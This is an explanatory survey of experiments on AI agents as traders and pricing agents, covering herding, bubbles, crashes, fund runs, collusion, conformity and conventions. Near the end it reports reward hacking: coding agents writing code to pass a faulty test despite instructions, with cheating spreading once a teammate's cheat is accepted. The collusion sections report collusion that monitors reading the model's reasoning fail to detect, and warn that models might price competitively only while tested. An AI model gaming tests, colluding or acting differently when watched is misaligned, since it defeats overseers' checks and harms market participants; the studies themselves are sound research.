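Traders who infer too much from other people's orders may start to herd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested whether language models do this by repeating a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino. In the original, 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each had a private signal that was right 70% of the time and could also see earlier orders. Hansen and Lee used four models that are now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro.

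In one version, the price responded fully to each order, so traders always did best by following their own signals. The AI agents followed theirs in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In the other version, the market maker thought there was only a 15% chance that any news existed, so the price moved too slowly and herding, or copying earlier traders, could be profitable. The agents followed their own signals in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals. The agents never herded, although herding would have been profitable in 37% of decisions.

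In an updated account with the same title, Hansen and Lee (2026) describe a missed opportunity. The price was 62 after four buy orders and one sale. A Claude 3.7 agent decided to sell if its signal was unfavourable, because it used the signal alone to value the asset at 30. But there had been three more buy orders than sales, which made the high value about 11.5 times as likely as the low one. An unfavourable signal multiplies those odds by 3/7, which leaves them at about 5 to 1. The asset was therefore worth about 83 on average, more than its price, so the agent should have bought.

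Asking the agents to act as professional traders who maximise profit did not make them herd, but they began to herd once the instructions stated when herding would be profitable. They then herded profitably in 47% of decisions in the slow-moving market, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the experiment's currency.

An agent that follows the herd and buys regardless of its own information reveals nothing new to the market. When prices adjust slowly, users may earn more from agents that herd, but prices would be more accurate if the agents acted on their own information. Hansen and Lee expect financial firms to tune agents for profit, but point out that a real firm does not know in advance when herding is the best choice.

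The agents' independence also depended on the colours used to show the information. Hansen and Lee originally used white for a favourable signal and blue for an unfavourable one. When they used red for favourable and green for unfavourable, a quarter of decisions were the opposite of what the signals implied. These errors came from Claude 3.5, which got every decision backwards, while the newer Claude 3.7 was largely unaffected. If many traders had relied on Claude 3.5, they would all have misread the news in the same way without copying each other.

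### Bubbles

In a bubble, an asset trades far above its fundamental value. Henning and colleagues tested language models in a type of market in which human traders often produce bubbles. Each market had 20 copies of one model, and each copy started with four shares and 100 units of cash. A share paid a dividend of either 0.40 or 1.00 per period, with equal probability, while cash earned 5% interest. After 30 periods, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. A share's fundamental value was always 14, because 14 units of cash earned 0.70 in interest per period, the same as the average dividend.

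The typical gap between price and value was about 0.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 with GPT-4o and 5 with GPT-3.5. The gap for the average price across 19 human markets was about 21. These figures are square roots of the published mean squared errors. Henning and colleagues also ran three markets that mixed six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, but the third formed a bubble, with a lower peak than the human average.

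The finding of muted bubbles did not hold for every model. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) ran a similar market over 20 periods with 14 models. DeepSeek V3 priced the asset almost perfectly. The typical pricing error was over 10 for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, but only about 0.2 for the newer Llama 3.3 70B. Across the models, agents tended to expect recent price rises to continue. Bubbles shrank when instructions discouraged such habits and grew when instructions encouraged them.

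Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found an even wider range among 15 models. In their experiment, six agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods, and the forecasts themselves determined the price:

price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

Here 3 is the average dividend, 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%, and the fundamental value is 60. If all six agents forecast 60, the price is (60 + 3)/1.05 = 60. If they all forecast 100, the price is (100 + 3)/1.05, or about 98. A shared mistake therefore produces a price close to the mistaken forecast, with only a weak pull back towards 60.

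Saxena and colleagues defined a bubble as a price that stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Five of the six human markets in the original experiment had one. When all six agents ran on the same model, five of the 15 models produced bubbles at least some of the time. Prices stayed at or very near 60 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini. The other seven models avoided bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts.

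Moderately capable models seemed most likely to form bubbles. They could project an accelerating trend but did not settle on the fundamental value. Qwen3-14B, for example, formed bubbles only when its reasoning mode was on.

Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times. Only two of the six formed bubbles in markets of their own, but the mixed market formed one in about half the runs. If these two forecast 200 and the other four forecast 60, the average forecast is about 107 and the price rises to about 104. Agents earned nothing for a forecast that missed by more than 7, so an agent that kept forecasting 60 would earn nothing while the price was above 67. It could earn more by raising its forecast to follow the trend, which would push the price higher.

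Saxena and colleagues placed Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, one at a time, with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both started by forecasting 60, then switched to following the trend when this did not work. Gemini also tried to predict the other agents' forecasts. It earned an average of 536 per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents in its group, while GPT-5 Mini earned 320. The more profitable Gemini also made price swings sharper, while GPT-5 Mini slowed them down. Bubbles took about 6.1 periods to form with Gemini, 6.6 with Qwen alone and 9.2 with GPT-5 Mini.

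The original experiment dates from 2008, so some of the models may have been trained on descriptions of it. Gemini sometimes referred to the price equation, which was not in its instructions. It did not simply reproduce the human results, but any advantage from prior exposure to the experiment would not carry over to real markets.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments reward different kinds of reasoning.

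| Experiment | Can one trader work out the value alone? | What determines the price? | Can a trader profit by correcting a wrong price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galanis | Usually not | A formula that responds to each order | Yes |
| Hansen and Lee | No | A market maker that revises its estimate after each order | Yes |
| Henning and colleagues | Yes | Offers to buy and sell | Yes |
| Ouyang and Sui | Yes | Offers to buy and sell | Yes |
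| Saxena and colleagues | Yes | The average forecast | No |

Henning and colleagues gave every agent the numbers needed to calculate the true value, and agents that calculated it could profit by selling above 14. Saxena and colleagues also supplied the numbers, but paid agents only for predicting the next price, so knowing the true value was not enough to do well. Real investors have both incentives. They care about a share's value if they plan to hold it for its dividends, but care more about what other people will pay if they plan to sell it tomorrow.

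The trading system can also prevent agents from using what they know. Struski and colleagues ran double auctions with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, in which supply matched demand at $2.00. By the fifth round, trades typically differed from this price by 3.5% among people, 11.7% among GPT-5.4 mini agents, 15.6% among GPT-5.4 agents and 28.1% among Gemini 3.1 Pro agents. GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers by only a cent at a time, and many rounds ended before they had agreed on mutually profitable trades. The market maker in Galanis's experiment avoids this problem because it accepts every order.

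Results also vary with the model, and more capable models do not always do better. Stronger models helped in three of Galanis's puzzles, but the smallest of the three models in the double auctions produced the most efficient market. Saxena and colleagues found that good results from single-model markets may not carry over to markets that mix models.

The studies judge AI traders against different standards. Henning and colleagues compared them with people who formed large bubbles, while Galanis compared them with perfectly rational traders. Ross and colleagues found that, in normal conditions, AI traders made prices more accurate than traders who bought and sold at random did, which is an easier test. AI traders could do better than both the people and the random traders and still fall short of perfectly rational ones. For a real market, the relevant comparison is with the traders they would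 replace.

### Faster news and less research

In all these experiments, the traders get their information for free, so the results cannot show whether agents would displace research. Displacing research could make prices less accurate, even if prices reflected published news faster.

Suppose a company's unexpectedly good results will eventually raise its share price by 10%. In one market, analysts who visit its shops push the price up by 6% over the month before the announcement, and the remaining 4% follows within an hour of it. In another, nobody does research, and agents raise the price by 10% within a second of the announcement. The second market absorbs the news faster, but its price is less accurate during the month before.

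Some field evidence suggests that language models speed up price reactions. Lopez-Lira and Tang found that the value of GPT-4's predictions declined, as one would expect if prices were absorbing headlines sooner. Prices also reacted more slowly during ChatGPT outages. But these studies mostly concern people using language models, and they don't show what would happen if agents did most of the trading.

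Galanis cites a 2026 study by Sheng and colleagues, which found that hedge funds using generative AI earned 2–4% more per year than other funds, after adjusting for expected returns. These profits are weaker evidence of accurate prices, because a fund can make money by trading on an announcement a moment before everyone else, which does little for accuracy. Funds that adopt AI early may also differ from others in ways the adjustment misses.

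The evidence that automation reduces research, such as Weller's 2018 study, predates language models. Galanis recounts other studies, which found that trading algorithms made it easier to trade and helped prices incorporate information. These findings can both be true because the studies measured different things. Language models might not repeat this pattern, since they can do some of the research themselves.

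### What live-market data could settle

Prediction markets offer the most direct test, and AI models already trade in them. *Prediction Arena* (2026) describes a test in which models can search the web and trade on two large exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. On Polymarket, they can look for opportunities across the whole exchange. A model that makes a profit may have found a mispriced contract, but the profit alone does not show how accurate the market would have been without the model's trades.

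An exchange could test whether AI agents make prices more accurate by letting them trade in a random half of its new contracts and excluding them from the rest. Researchers would then compare the squared errors of prices in the two halves a week before each question was resolved. If an event happens, a price of 0.70 has a squared error of 0.09 and a price of 0.80 has a squared error of 0.04. A lower average error across thousands of contracts in the half open to agents would show that they had made prices more accurate. Researchers would also need to check whether human traders had moved from one half to the other, since that could change the result.

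Stockbrokers could mark which orders came from AI agents, so researchers could track what happened to prices afterwards. If agents pushed prices up and they stayed there, the agents' orders probably contained information. If prices usually fell back within days, the orders were probably adding errors or temporary pressure.

Researchers could also measure how much of each price change came before a company announced its results and how much came after. They would need to track this as agents' share of trading grew, ideally at brokers that introduced agents at different times. If prices reacted faster to announcements but moved less in the right direction beforehand, agents would probably be speeding up the use of public news while displacing research. If prices instead moved more in the right direction beforehand, without an increase in leaks, agents would probably be finding facts that human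 traders had missed.

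## Whether AI traders make crashes and collusion more likely

A price can be wrong even when traders know it is. An investor who thinks a share is cheap will still sell it if an automatic rule requires her to cut risk. A trader who knows that a share is worth more than its price may buy only a little, because he earns more while the price stays low. AI agents could therefore cause crashes by selling at the same moment, and could keep prices wrong for longer by learning to jointly limit their trading.

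Automatic selling is much older than AI agents. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* recounts that in October 1987, investors had $60–90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, a method that used formulas to sell shares as prices fell. Each formula was meant to protect its user, but they all triggered sales during the same crash.

### Advice agents that sell together

Saurabh Kohli's *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* simulates what might happen if AI agents managed a noticeable share of people's investments. Each client's agent forms views on 20 large US companies, adjusts the portfolio and trades. The underlying returns come from 8,312 days of real stock data between 1990 and 2022, and the agents' orders then push prices up or down. Selling four times as much moves a price only about twice as far, which is consistent with studies of real orders.

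Automatic rules can override an agent's views. Half the agents have a volatility target, which cuts the client's holdings when prices swing too much. Three in ten have a drawdown rule, which halves the holdings once the portfolio falls 15% from its peak. Clients also consult their agents more often after large market moves.

Kohli first calculated how many independent decision-makers the agents' views amount to:

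effective number = 1 / ((1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H))

Here h is the share of variation in views that comes from clients' own circumstances, and c is the share of the remaining variation that all models have in common. H is the chance that two random clients use the same provider. It was 0.66 in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use. With H at 0.66, h at 0.4 and c at 0.48, the effective number is about 2.0, however many clients there are. Spreading clients across very many providers would raise it only to 3.5.

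Kohli took the value of c from Ross and colleagues' experiment, so this result does not independently confirm the similar ceiling they found. The value of h is an assumption. The effective number would be 1.5 if h were 0.2 and about 6 if h were 0.8.

In the simulation, the similarity of agents' views did not make market-wide falls worse, even though the market had only two effective decision-makers. An agent that prefers one company usually buys its shares and sells another's, so agents with the same views crowd into the same few shares while the market as a whole barely moves. When Kohli made agents act on their views more boldly, extreme five-day moves in single shares rose from 3.9% to 4.85%, but extreme falls in the whole market stayed at just under 2%.

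Market-wide falls came from automation. When volatility rises, thousands of volatility targets trigger cuts to all clients' holdings on the same day. Kohli compared the agents with a traditional robo-adviser, an automated service that used the same views but reviewed each client only every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The worst falls the AI agents caused were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as those the robo-adviser caused. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the estimate was 1.82, give or take 0.79, when agents held 5% of the market.

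Shared models did matter when a provider's agents received a false pessimistic signal. The market fell by 1.05% when the signal went to the largest provider's agents, compared with 0.19% when it went to those of one of ten equal providers. When every provider received the signal, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of the providers' market shares. The reassuring result about shared views therefore depends on models disagreeing mostly about which stocks to hold. If real models often became pessimistic about stocks in general after the same news, their similarity could cause market-wide selling too.

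Kohli also replayed past crises in simulation, with AI agents holding 10% of the market. The agents were dangerous mainly in fast crashes. In the 2020 crash, they deepened the fall by 8.58 percentage points, from about 40% to 48%. They deepened the 1998 fall by only 2.5 points. In 2008, they raised the lowest point slightly, because they sold early in the long decline and began buying again before it ended.

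### Measuring the risk and reducing it

A regulator who watched only ordinary volatility would miss all this. Agents holding 15% of the simulated market raised its annual volatility from 19.5% to just 19.7%. Kohli therefore proposes a fragility index, which a regulator could calculate from public prices and the agents' total buying and selling:

index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √(variation in agents' daily net trading) / (1 − κ)

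Y measures how strongly orders move prices, and σ is the market's daily volatility. The variation is a standard deviation, expressed as a fraction of a normal day's trading. κ measures feedback. If κ is 0.2, a 1% fall triggers enough selling to push prices down another 0.2%, which triggers a little more selling, and so on. If Y is 1, σ is 1% and the variation is 4%, the index is 20 without feedback and 25 with a κ of 0.2.

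Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated economies with widely different settings, using the first half of each to forecast the worst falls in the second. In economies held back for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in those falls. The agents' share of the market explained 23%, and the concentration of providers explained none. The feedback term added nothing to the forecasts, because feedback was weak in most of these economies. The typical error was still 39 basis points, compared with a median fall of 87 basis points.

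No single firm has the totals needed for the index, and firms can't simply hand over their clients' trades. But they can add up their figures without revealing them. Suppose three platforms' clients sold 20, 30 and 10 million shares. The first two platforms agree on a random number, 7, which the first adds to its figure and the second subtracts. The second and third do the same with 4. They report 27, 27 and 6, which hide the true figures but still add up to 60. The system also adds a little random noise to the total so that nobody can work out one client's trades. The noise made no measurable difference to Kohli's results with ten million clients, but with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, it triggered a trading limit on many days when none was needed.

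That limit was one of several remedies Kohli tested, with AI agents holding 5% of the market.

| Change | Effect on the agents' worst market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No clear effect |
| Much more personalised views | 6% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Varied settings for clients' risk rules | 52% smaller |
| A breaker that limits agents' trading on heavy days | 35% smaller |
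| Spread trades, varied settings and breaker together | 63% smaller |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients, and its breaker tripped on only 0.7% of days. The best remedy depends on the rule causing the sales. When every agent used a volatility target, varying the settings reduced the worst falls by 65%. With drawdown rules, varying the settings made no clear difference, and spreading out the trades worked better.

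The 63% figure stayed between 59% and 70% when Kohli changed 14 of the simulation's assumptions, but every test kept the simulation's basic structure. The agents follow formulas and are not language models. The simulation also has no hedge funds that might buy when the agents sell, or sell first because they expect the agents to sell. The market shares are hypothetical, and 10% of the US stock market would be trillions of dollars, far more than Robinhood's agentic accounts hold. The comparison between remedies is more useful than the predicted losses, because errors in the assumed market share or price impact would affect every remedy in much the same way.

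### Runs on a fund

Because Kohli's agents sell by rule, the simulation can't show whether AI investors would choose to join a run. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, tested this with a game about a fund that 50 investors own equally. Thirty of them can each take out 1 now or stay. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If W investors leave, each one who stays receives

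2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ is the strength of the fund's investments. With θ at 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody leaves, 1.00 if 20 leave and 0.79 if 29 leave. It is therefore sensible to stay if the others will stay and to leave if they will leave. Below 0.5, leaving is always better, and above roughly 0.77, staying is.

Some of the investors were Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error. Each keeps a running score for every action in every situation. It usually takes the highest-scoring action but sometimes experiments, less often as training goes on. These programs coordinated well at first. They all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher.

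Anand and colleagues then made the fund risky. It now earned 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, so the average payoff was unchanged. The Q-learning investors began leaving even when θ was about 0.85. Suppose θ is 0.8, everyone stays and a program has correctly scored staying at 1.6. Each new payoff counts for 10% of the updated score, so five failures in a row reduce it to 0.94, which is less than the certain 1 from leaving. The chance that any given five rounds all fail is only about 1 in 3,000, but the programs trained for half a million rounds. Once a program switches to leaving, it seldom tries staying again and so seldom corrects its low score for staying. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too. Each departure also reduces what the others earn by staying.

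The language-model investors, all copies of DeepSeek-R1, worked out the average payoff and largely ignored the risk, but they had trouble predicting one another. When they had identical instructions and θ was 0.55, some copies expected the others to stay, some expected them to leave, and some gave every other investor a 50% chance of leaving, so only part of the group left. When each copy instead received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, they all reasoned that the others would leave below some cut-off, and their behaviour closely matched what economic theory predicts.

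This qualifies the fear that copies of one model will always act alike. They did when one choice was clearly better, but not when the right choice depended on what the others would do. Each copy also decided only once, without seeing anyone else's decision. In a real run, investors can see withdrawals growing, which might give language models the shared expectation they lacked here. The Q-learning result can't be applied to customers' language-model agents, which don't learn this way. It is more relevant to trading firms that train their own algorithms, and Anand and colleagues want regulators to find out which firms use which kind of AI.

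### How pricing programs learn to collude

Firms can collude without any agreement (tacit collusion) because retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer et al., 2026) uses a standard game in which two firms sell similar products that cost $1 to make. Each firm earns $22.30 a round if both charge the competitive price of $1.47, and $33.75 if both charge the monopoly price of $1.93.

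One firm could then undercut the other by charging about $1.66 and earn about $41.20 in that round. Both firms would be tempted to do this if the game ended there. But if the rival cuts its price in response and both firms spend just one round at the competitive price, the firm that cut first loses about $11.50 in that round, more than the $7.40 it gained. A firm that expects this has a reason to keep its price high.

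In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that Q-learning programs can discover such strategies without communicating or being told to cooperate. The programs learned to answer a price cut with cuts of their own and then return gradually to high prices. The result was worrying in theory, but Riemer and colleagues point out that few firms would want a program that starts by setting prices more or less at random.

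Language models start with some information about pricing. In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that GPT-4 agents told simply to maximise profit settled on prices above the competitive level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that small changes in the instructions substantially changed how far above that level the agents went. Agents given one prompt wrote more about keeping prices up, while agents given another wrote more about undercutting.

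Riemer and colleagues repeated the game with a small DeepSeek model that anyone can download. Two copies started near the competitive price and played 300 rounds. Their average price was $1.67, and their profits rose 44% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

When the instructions told the copies not to collude, the average price rose to $1.90 but profits fell to only 19% of the way, which looks like poor pricing rather than a successful cartel. The larger GPT-5.4 followed such instructions better. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) likewise reports that a simple instruction could disrupt collusion between copies of GPT-5-mini. Collusion may therefore survive a ban mainly among weak models.

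More troubling, the reasoning that models write down before they act may not reveal collusion. Riemer and colleagues altered the DeepSeek model's internal activity while it was writing. Depending on the direction of the change, profits ranged from almost the competitive level to 78% of the way to the monopoly level. But a separate model that read the reasoning put the chance of collusion at 32–34% throughout, and seven AI judges also failed to track the change. A regulator who reads an agent's reasoning could miss collusion that is obvious from its prices. Riemer and colleagues would require firms to show how their agents set prices in practice before deploying them.

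Agents can keep prices high without having learned to retaliate. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce and kept prices above the competitive level. The paper infers intentional collusion, partly because it calculates that firms choosing their best responses to each other would have reached the competitive outcome within six steps. But prices could also have stayed high because GPT-4 failed to find those best responses.

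Some features of these games favour collusion. The same few sellers meet repeatedly, demand stays constant, and the sellers usually all run on one model. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, pairing an agent that valued future profits with one that considered only immediate profit weakened collusion. Pairing a large model with a small one did not, because the small one tended to follow the large one's prices. Riemer and colleagues reply that real markets also have features that help sellers collude, such as predictable seasons and long-standing competitors. The experiments fit two petrol stations on the same road better than an online marketplace where new sellers arrive every week.

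### Collusion among traders

Traders with private information collude by trading less on it. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1. If they compete, each buys about 3,330 shares, the price reaches $106.67 and each gains about $11,100. If each buys only 2,500, the price stops at $105 and each gains $12,500. This hurts whoever sold to them too cheaply and everyone who relies on the price, since it is now further from what the share is worth.

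Each trader could do better still by secretly buying 3,750 shares while the other held back. That would earn about $14,100 but push the price to $106.25. In a quiet market, the other trader would notice and could retaliate by trading aggressively for a while, which discourages cheating. But when other people's orders move the price by several dollars a day, an extra $1.25 wouldn't be enough to show that anyone had cheated.

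Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, let Q-learning programs trade in a more complicated simulated market of this type. When random trading was low and other investors did little to correct the price, the programs learned to limit their trades and to retaliate if the price moved too far. When random trading was high, they also earned excess profits, but because they undervalued large trades. These trades had more variable results, so the programs were more likely to abandon them after a bad run and never learn their true value. This resembles the hot stove effect in the fund game, but here the mistake was profitable because every program made it. In both cases, prices contained less information, and other investors found it harder to trade without moving the price.

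Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement, and points out that the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. This objection matters for deciding whether anyone has broken the law, but the price is equally misleading whatever the behaviour is called. The objection applies better to the noisy markets, where the programs never learned to punish one another.

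Dou and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. The programs remembered only the previous round. They all used the same algorithm with identical settings, which helped them collude. A firm with a better algorithm might take the others' profits by trading more aggressively. Dou and colleagues think firms might avoid this because rivals would then upgrade too and everyone would earn less. That seems doubtful in a market with many trading firms, since any one of them could make money before the rest caught up.

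### Driving up prices for trend followers

The same researchers have since given their programs the ability to plan. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market that also contains trend followers, who buy because prices have risen. After good news, the planning programs buy together and drive the price above the asset's value. The trend followers then buy too, and the programs sell to them before the price falls back.

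Inflating a bubble together should be harder to sustain than holding back. Once the price is far too high, each program has a reason to sell before the others. If no large bubble forms, a program loses little by defecting, so the threat of punishment is weak. The programs overcame both problems without communicating, but bubbles appeared only when trend following was strong.

Language-model agents could do some of that trend following. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* cites research in which language models extrapolated recent movements about three times as strongly as people did when forecasting share returns. Professional firms' algorithms might then profit at the expense of small investors' agents, though nobody has yet tested the two together in this kind of market.

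Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, argues that these results should apply outside the laboratory more readily than experiments on people do, because an algorithm has no information about whether it is in a laboratory or a real market. But the two settings differ in other ways. The programs learned in a market whose rules stayed fixed, and their mistakes during training lost no money. A real firm's algorithm would have to learn while competitors changed their strategies, and it would lose money whenever it experimented. Language models might also detect a test, as Riemer and colleagues warn, and price competitively only until it ended.

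### Evidence that would settle the question

The best evidence on crashes would come from a sharp market fall in which AI agents held enough assets to affect prices. Investigators would need to know when each agent traded, which model it ran on, which risk rules its customer had set and whether a rule or the model's own judgment triggered each sale. If Kohli is right, accounts with the same risk rules would sell together even when they used different models, whereas if shared views are the greater danger, accounts on the same model would sell together even when their rules differed.

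Brokers could prepare for this now by randomly giving customers who have no preference slightly different settings for their risk rules, all within a suitable range. In the next sharp fall, they could see how much the variation spread out the selling. Investigators would also have to identify the buyers, because the fall would be smaller than Kohli predicts if other investors bought quickly. One episode might not be enough, since the simulation predicts very different results for a sudden crash like that of 2020 and a long decline like that of 2008. Investigators would again need records from brokers and model companies, and sometimes from customers' own software.

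Researchers could look for collusion without waiting for a crisis. A shop could cut its prices on randomly chosen days while researchers recorded how competitors' agents responded. If the agents repeatedly cut their prices and returned to the old high level once the shop did, they might be punishing competition. If they kept prices low whenever that would win customers, they would be competing. Researchers could also compare towns where one seller adopted a pricing agent with towns where all of them did. If profit margins rose only where all the sellers had agents, a better understanding of demand probably would not explain the increase.

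Goldstein notes that researchers can't yet see which traders in financial markets use which algorithms. With that information, they could check whether informed traders bought less on good news after adopting AI, and whether they all traded more aggressively for a time after one of them broke this pattern.

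## What happens when AI agents learn from one another

In most of the trading experiments, agents influenced one another only through prices and orders, but agents can also read one another's answers, arguments and finished work. It is hard to predict whether this helps a group, because mistakes can spread in the same way as corrections. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* that agents that learn quickly from their peers can also pick up bad behaviour quickly.

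### Conventions that no single agent preferred

A convention is a choice that works because other people make it too, such as driving on the left. Researchers use the naming game to study how conventions form. Two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't, and each then learns what the other picked. Nobody tells the agents that they belong to a larger group.

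In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with groups of 24 copies of one model, each with a record of its last five encounters. When the possible names were ten letters of the alphabet, every group settled on one letter, but groups settled on some letters far more often than others.

This happened even when individual agents had no favourite. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter, which is within the range of chance, so asking a single agent to pick a letter would not have revealed the bias. The bias came from how agents reacted to failure. An agent that failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M in 85% of cases, while one that failed with Q and then with M went back to Q in only 45%. By the third encounter, agents chose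 M 56% of the time, which made others more likely to succeed with M and stick to it.

Once a group had settled on one letter, the researchers added agents that always used the other. The share needed to convert the group ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues then varied the size of the group in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), which PNAS published in 2026. For each of four models, they measured how likely an agent was to choose each of two words with social meanings after every possible history of up to five encounters, 1,365 histories in all. This let them simulate groups of two to a million agents from the probabilities, without running the model each time. Every agent in a group ran on the same model.

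Some groups amplified a preference that individual agents already had, others developed one that individual agents lacked, and a few reversed the individual preference. Llama agents on their own preferred "straight" to "gay", for example, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Individual agents on all four models had nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her" while GPT and Llama groups converged on "his".

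Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended in "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the group grew. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so even a slight bias decides almost every run. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 51% of the time gives a majority of heads in about 53% of sets of 11 tosses, but in about 98% of sets of 10,001. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000.

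In Condorcet's theorem, larger groups become more predictable because they approach the right answer, but the naming game has no right answer. Shamim Quadir, who described the study for City St George's, University of London, says the researchers caution that the bias is internal to the task, meaning that it is a gap between what agents prefer individually and what the group chooses, rather than a departure from human values. The study is good evidence that tests of one agent, or of one group size, can miss how a group will behave, but it isn't evidence that large groups reason badly.

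### Giving way to a majority

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied opinions. They repeatedly picked one of 50 agents, showed it everyone else's opinion and asked which of two positions it supported. One formula fitted almost all the results for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions:

chance of choosing A = ½ × (1 + tanh(β × (m + h)))

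Here m measures the group's opinion, from −1 if everyone supports B to 1 if everyone supports A. The term h is the agents' own leaning towards A, and β is how strongly they follow the majority. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 60% of the time. But if 90% of the group supports B, m is −0.8 and an agent chooses A only 6% of the time. The majority for B therefore sustains itself, although every agent leans towards A. If h were 0.3, 12% would choose A, so support for B would fall from 90% to 88% and keep falling.

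By this test, groups could get stuck on an opinion that went against their own leaning for about 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. Outsiders could also push a group into this state. After 35 agents that never changed their minds joined a group of 50 and then left, the group kept the opinion they had imposed. This took many outsiders, though, and on renewable energy even 225 had no lasting effect.

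Conformity is easier to judge when the question has a correct answer. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had 23 models answer questions alone, then again after seeing four peers agree on a different answer. The researchers scripted the peers' answer, so they could make it right or wrong.

| Questions | Right answers that models gave up for the peers' wrong one | Wrong answers that models gave up for the peers' right one |
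|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 22.8% | 59.6% |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 54.8% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 71.0% | 94.3% |

Peers persuaded models more often when the peers were right, but this may be because the models held their wrong answers less firmly. Some of the models' right answers were lucky guesses, so Hussain and Nielbo looked at right answers that a model had kept when one wrong peer disagreed. Four wrong peers still overturned 15% of these on MMLU and 34% on GPQA.

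For comparison, *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) gives a figure of about 32% for the people in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, who heard a whole group give the same wrong answer. The comparison is loose because Asch's participants judged the lengths of lines and could see that the group was wrong.

The number of wrong peers affected the models' answers more than the peers' stated confidence did. On MMLU, one wrong peer led the models to change 11.2% of their right answers, about half as many as four wrong peers did. Four peers who said they were certain changed fewer answers (18.6%) than four who just stated their answer, while four who added a one-line reason changed slightly more (24.9%). Lee and colleagues cite a study in which agents with low confidence followed peers who seemed highly confident, so the effect may depend on how peers express their confidence.

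The strongest published instruction telling agents to stand firm, called Reflection, helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their right MMLU answers but made them accept 15.3 points fewer corrections. It therefore improves accuracy overall only if an agent that disagrees with all its peers is right about twice as often as they are.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, found that an agent's starting position also affects how easily its peers change its answer. They told Gemini 1.5 Flash that it had previously answered yes or no to a question, and then how many of its ten peers disagreed. On questions about attitudes, the model usually switched from yes to no once 63% of peers disagreed, but from no to yes only at about 93%. On questions about values, it switched from yes to no at 85% and from no to yes at 63%. Hilbert, in *Multi-AI-Agent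 Social Networks*, describes this as stubbornness that changes with the direction of persuasion.

The wording of the questions may explain part of it. The attitude questions asked, for instance, whether the model felt positive about green energy *because* it was morally right. An answer of no could reject that reason without rejecting green energy. The questions about values were simpler. The share of disagreeing peers needed to make a model switch also varied between models, and GPT-4o mini switched when only 40–50% disagreed.

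### Copying a cheat

Agents can copy one another's methods as well as opinions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, recording predictions before each one. The agents received programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions told them not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer.

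Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. An automatic check marked any code as accepted if it passed the visible tests.

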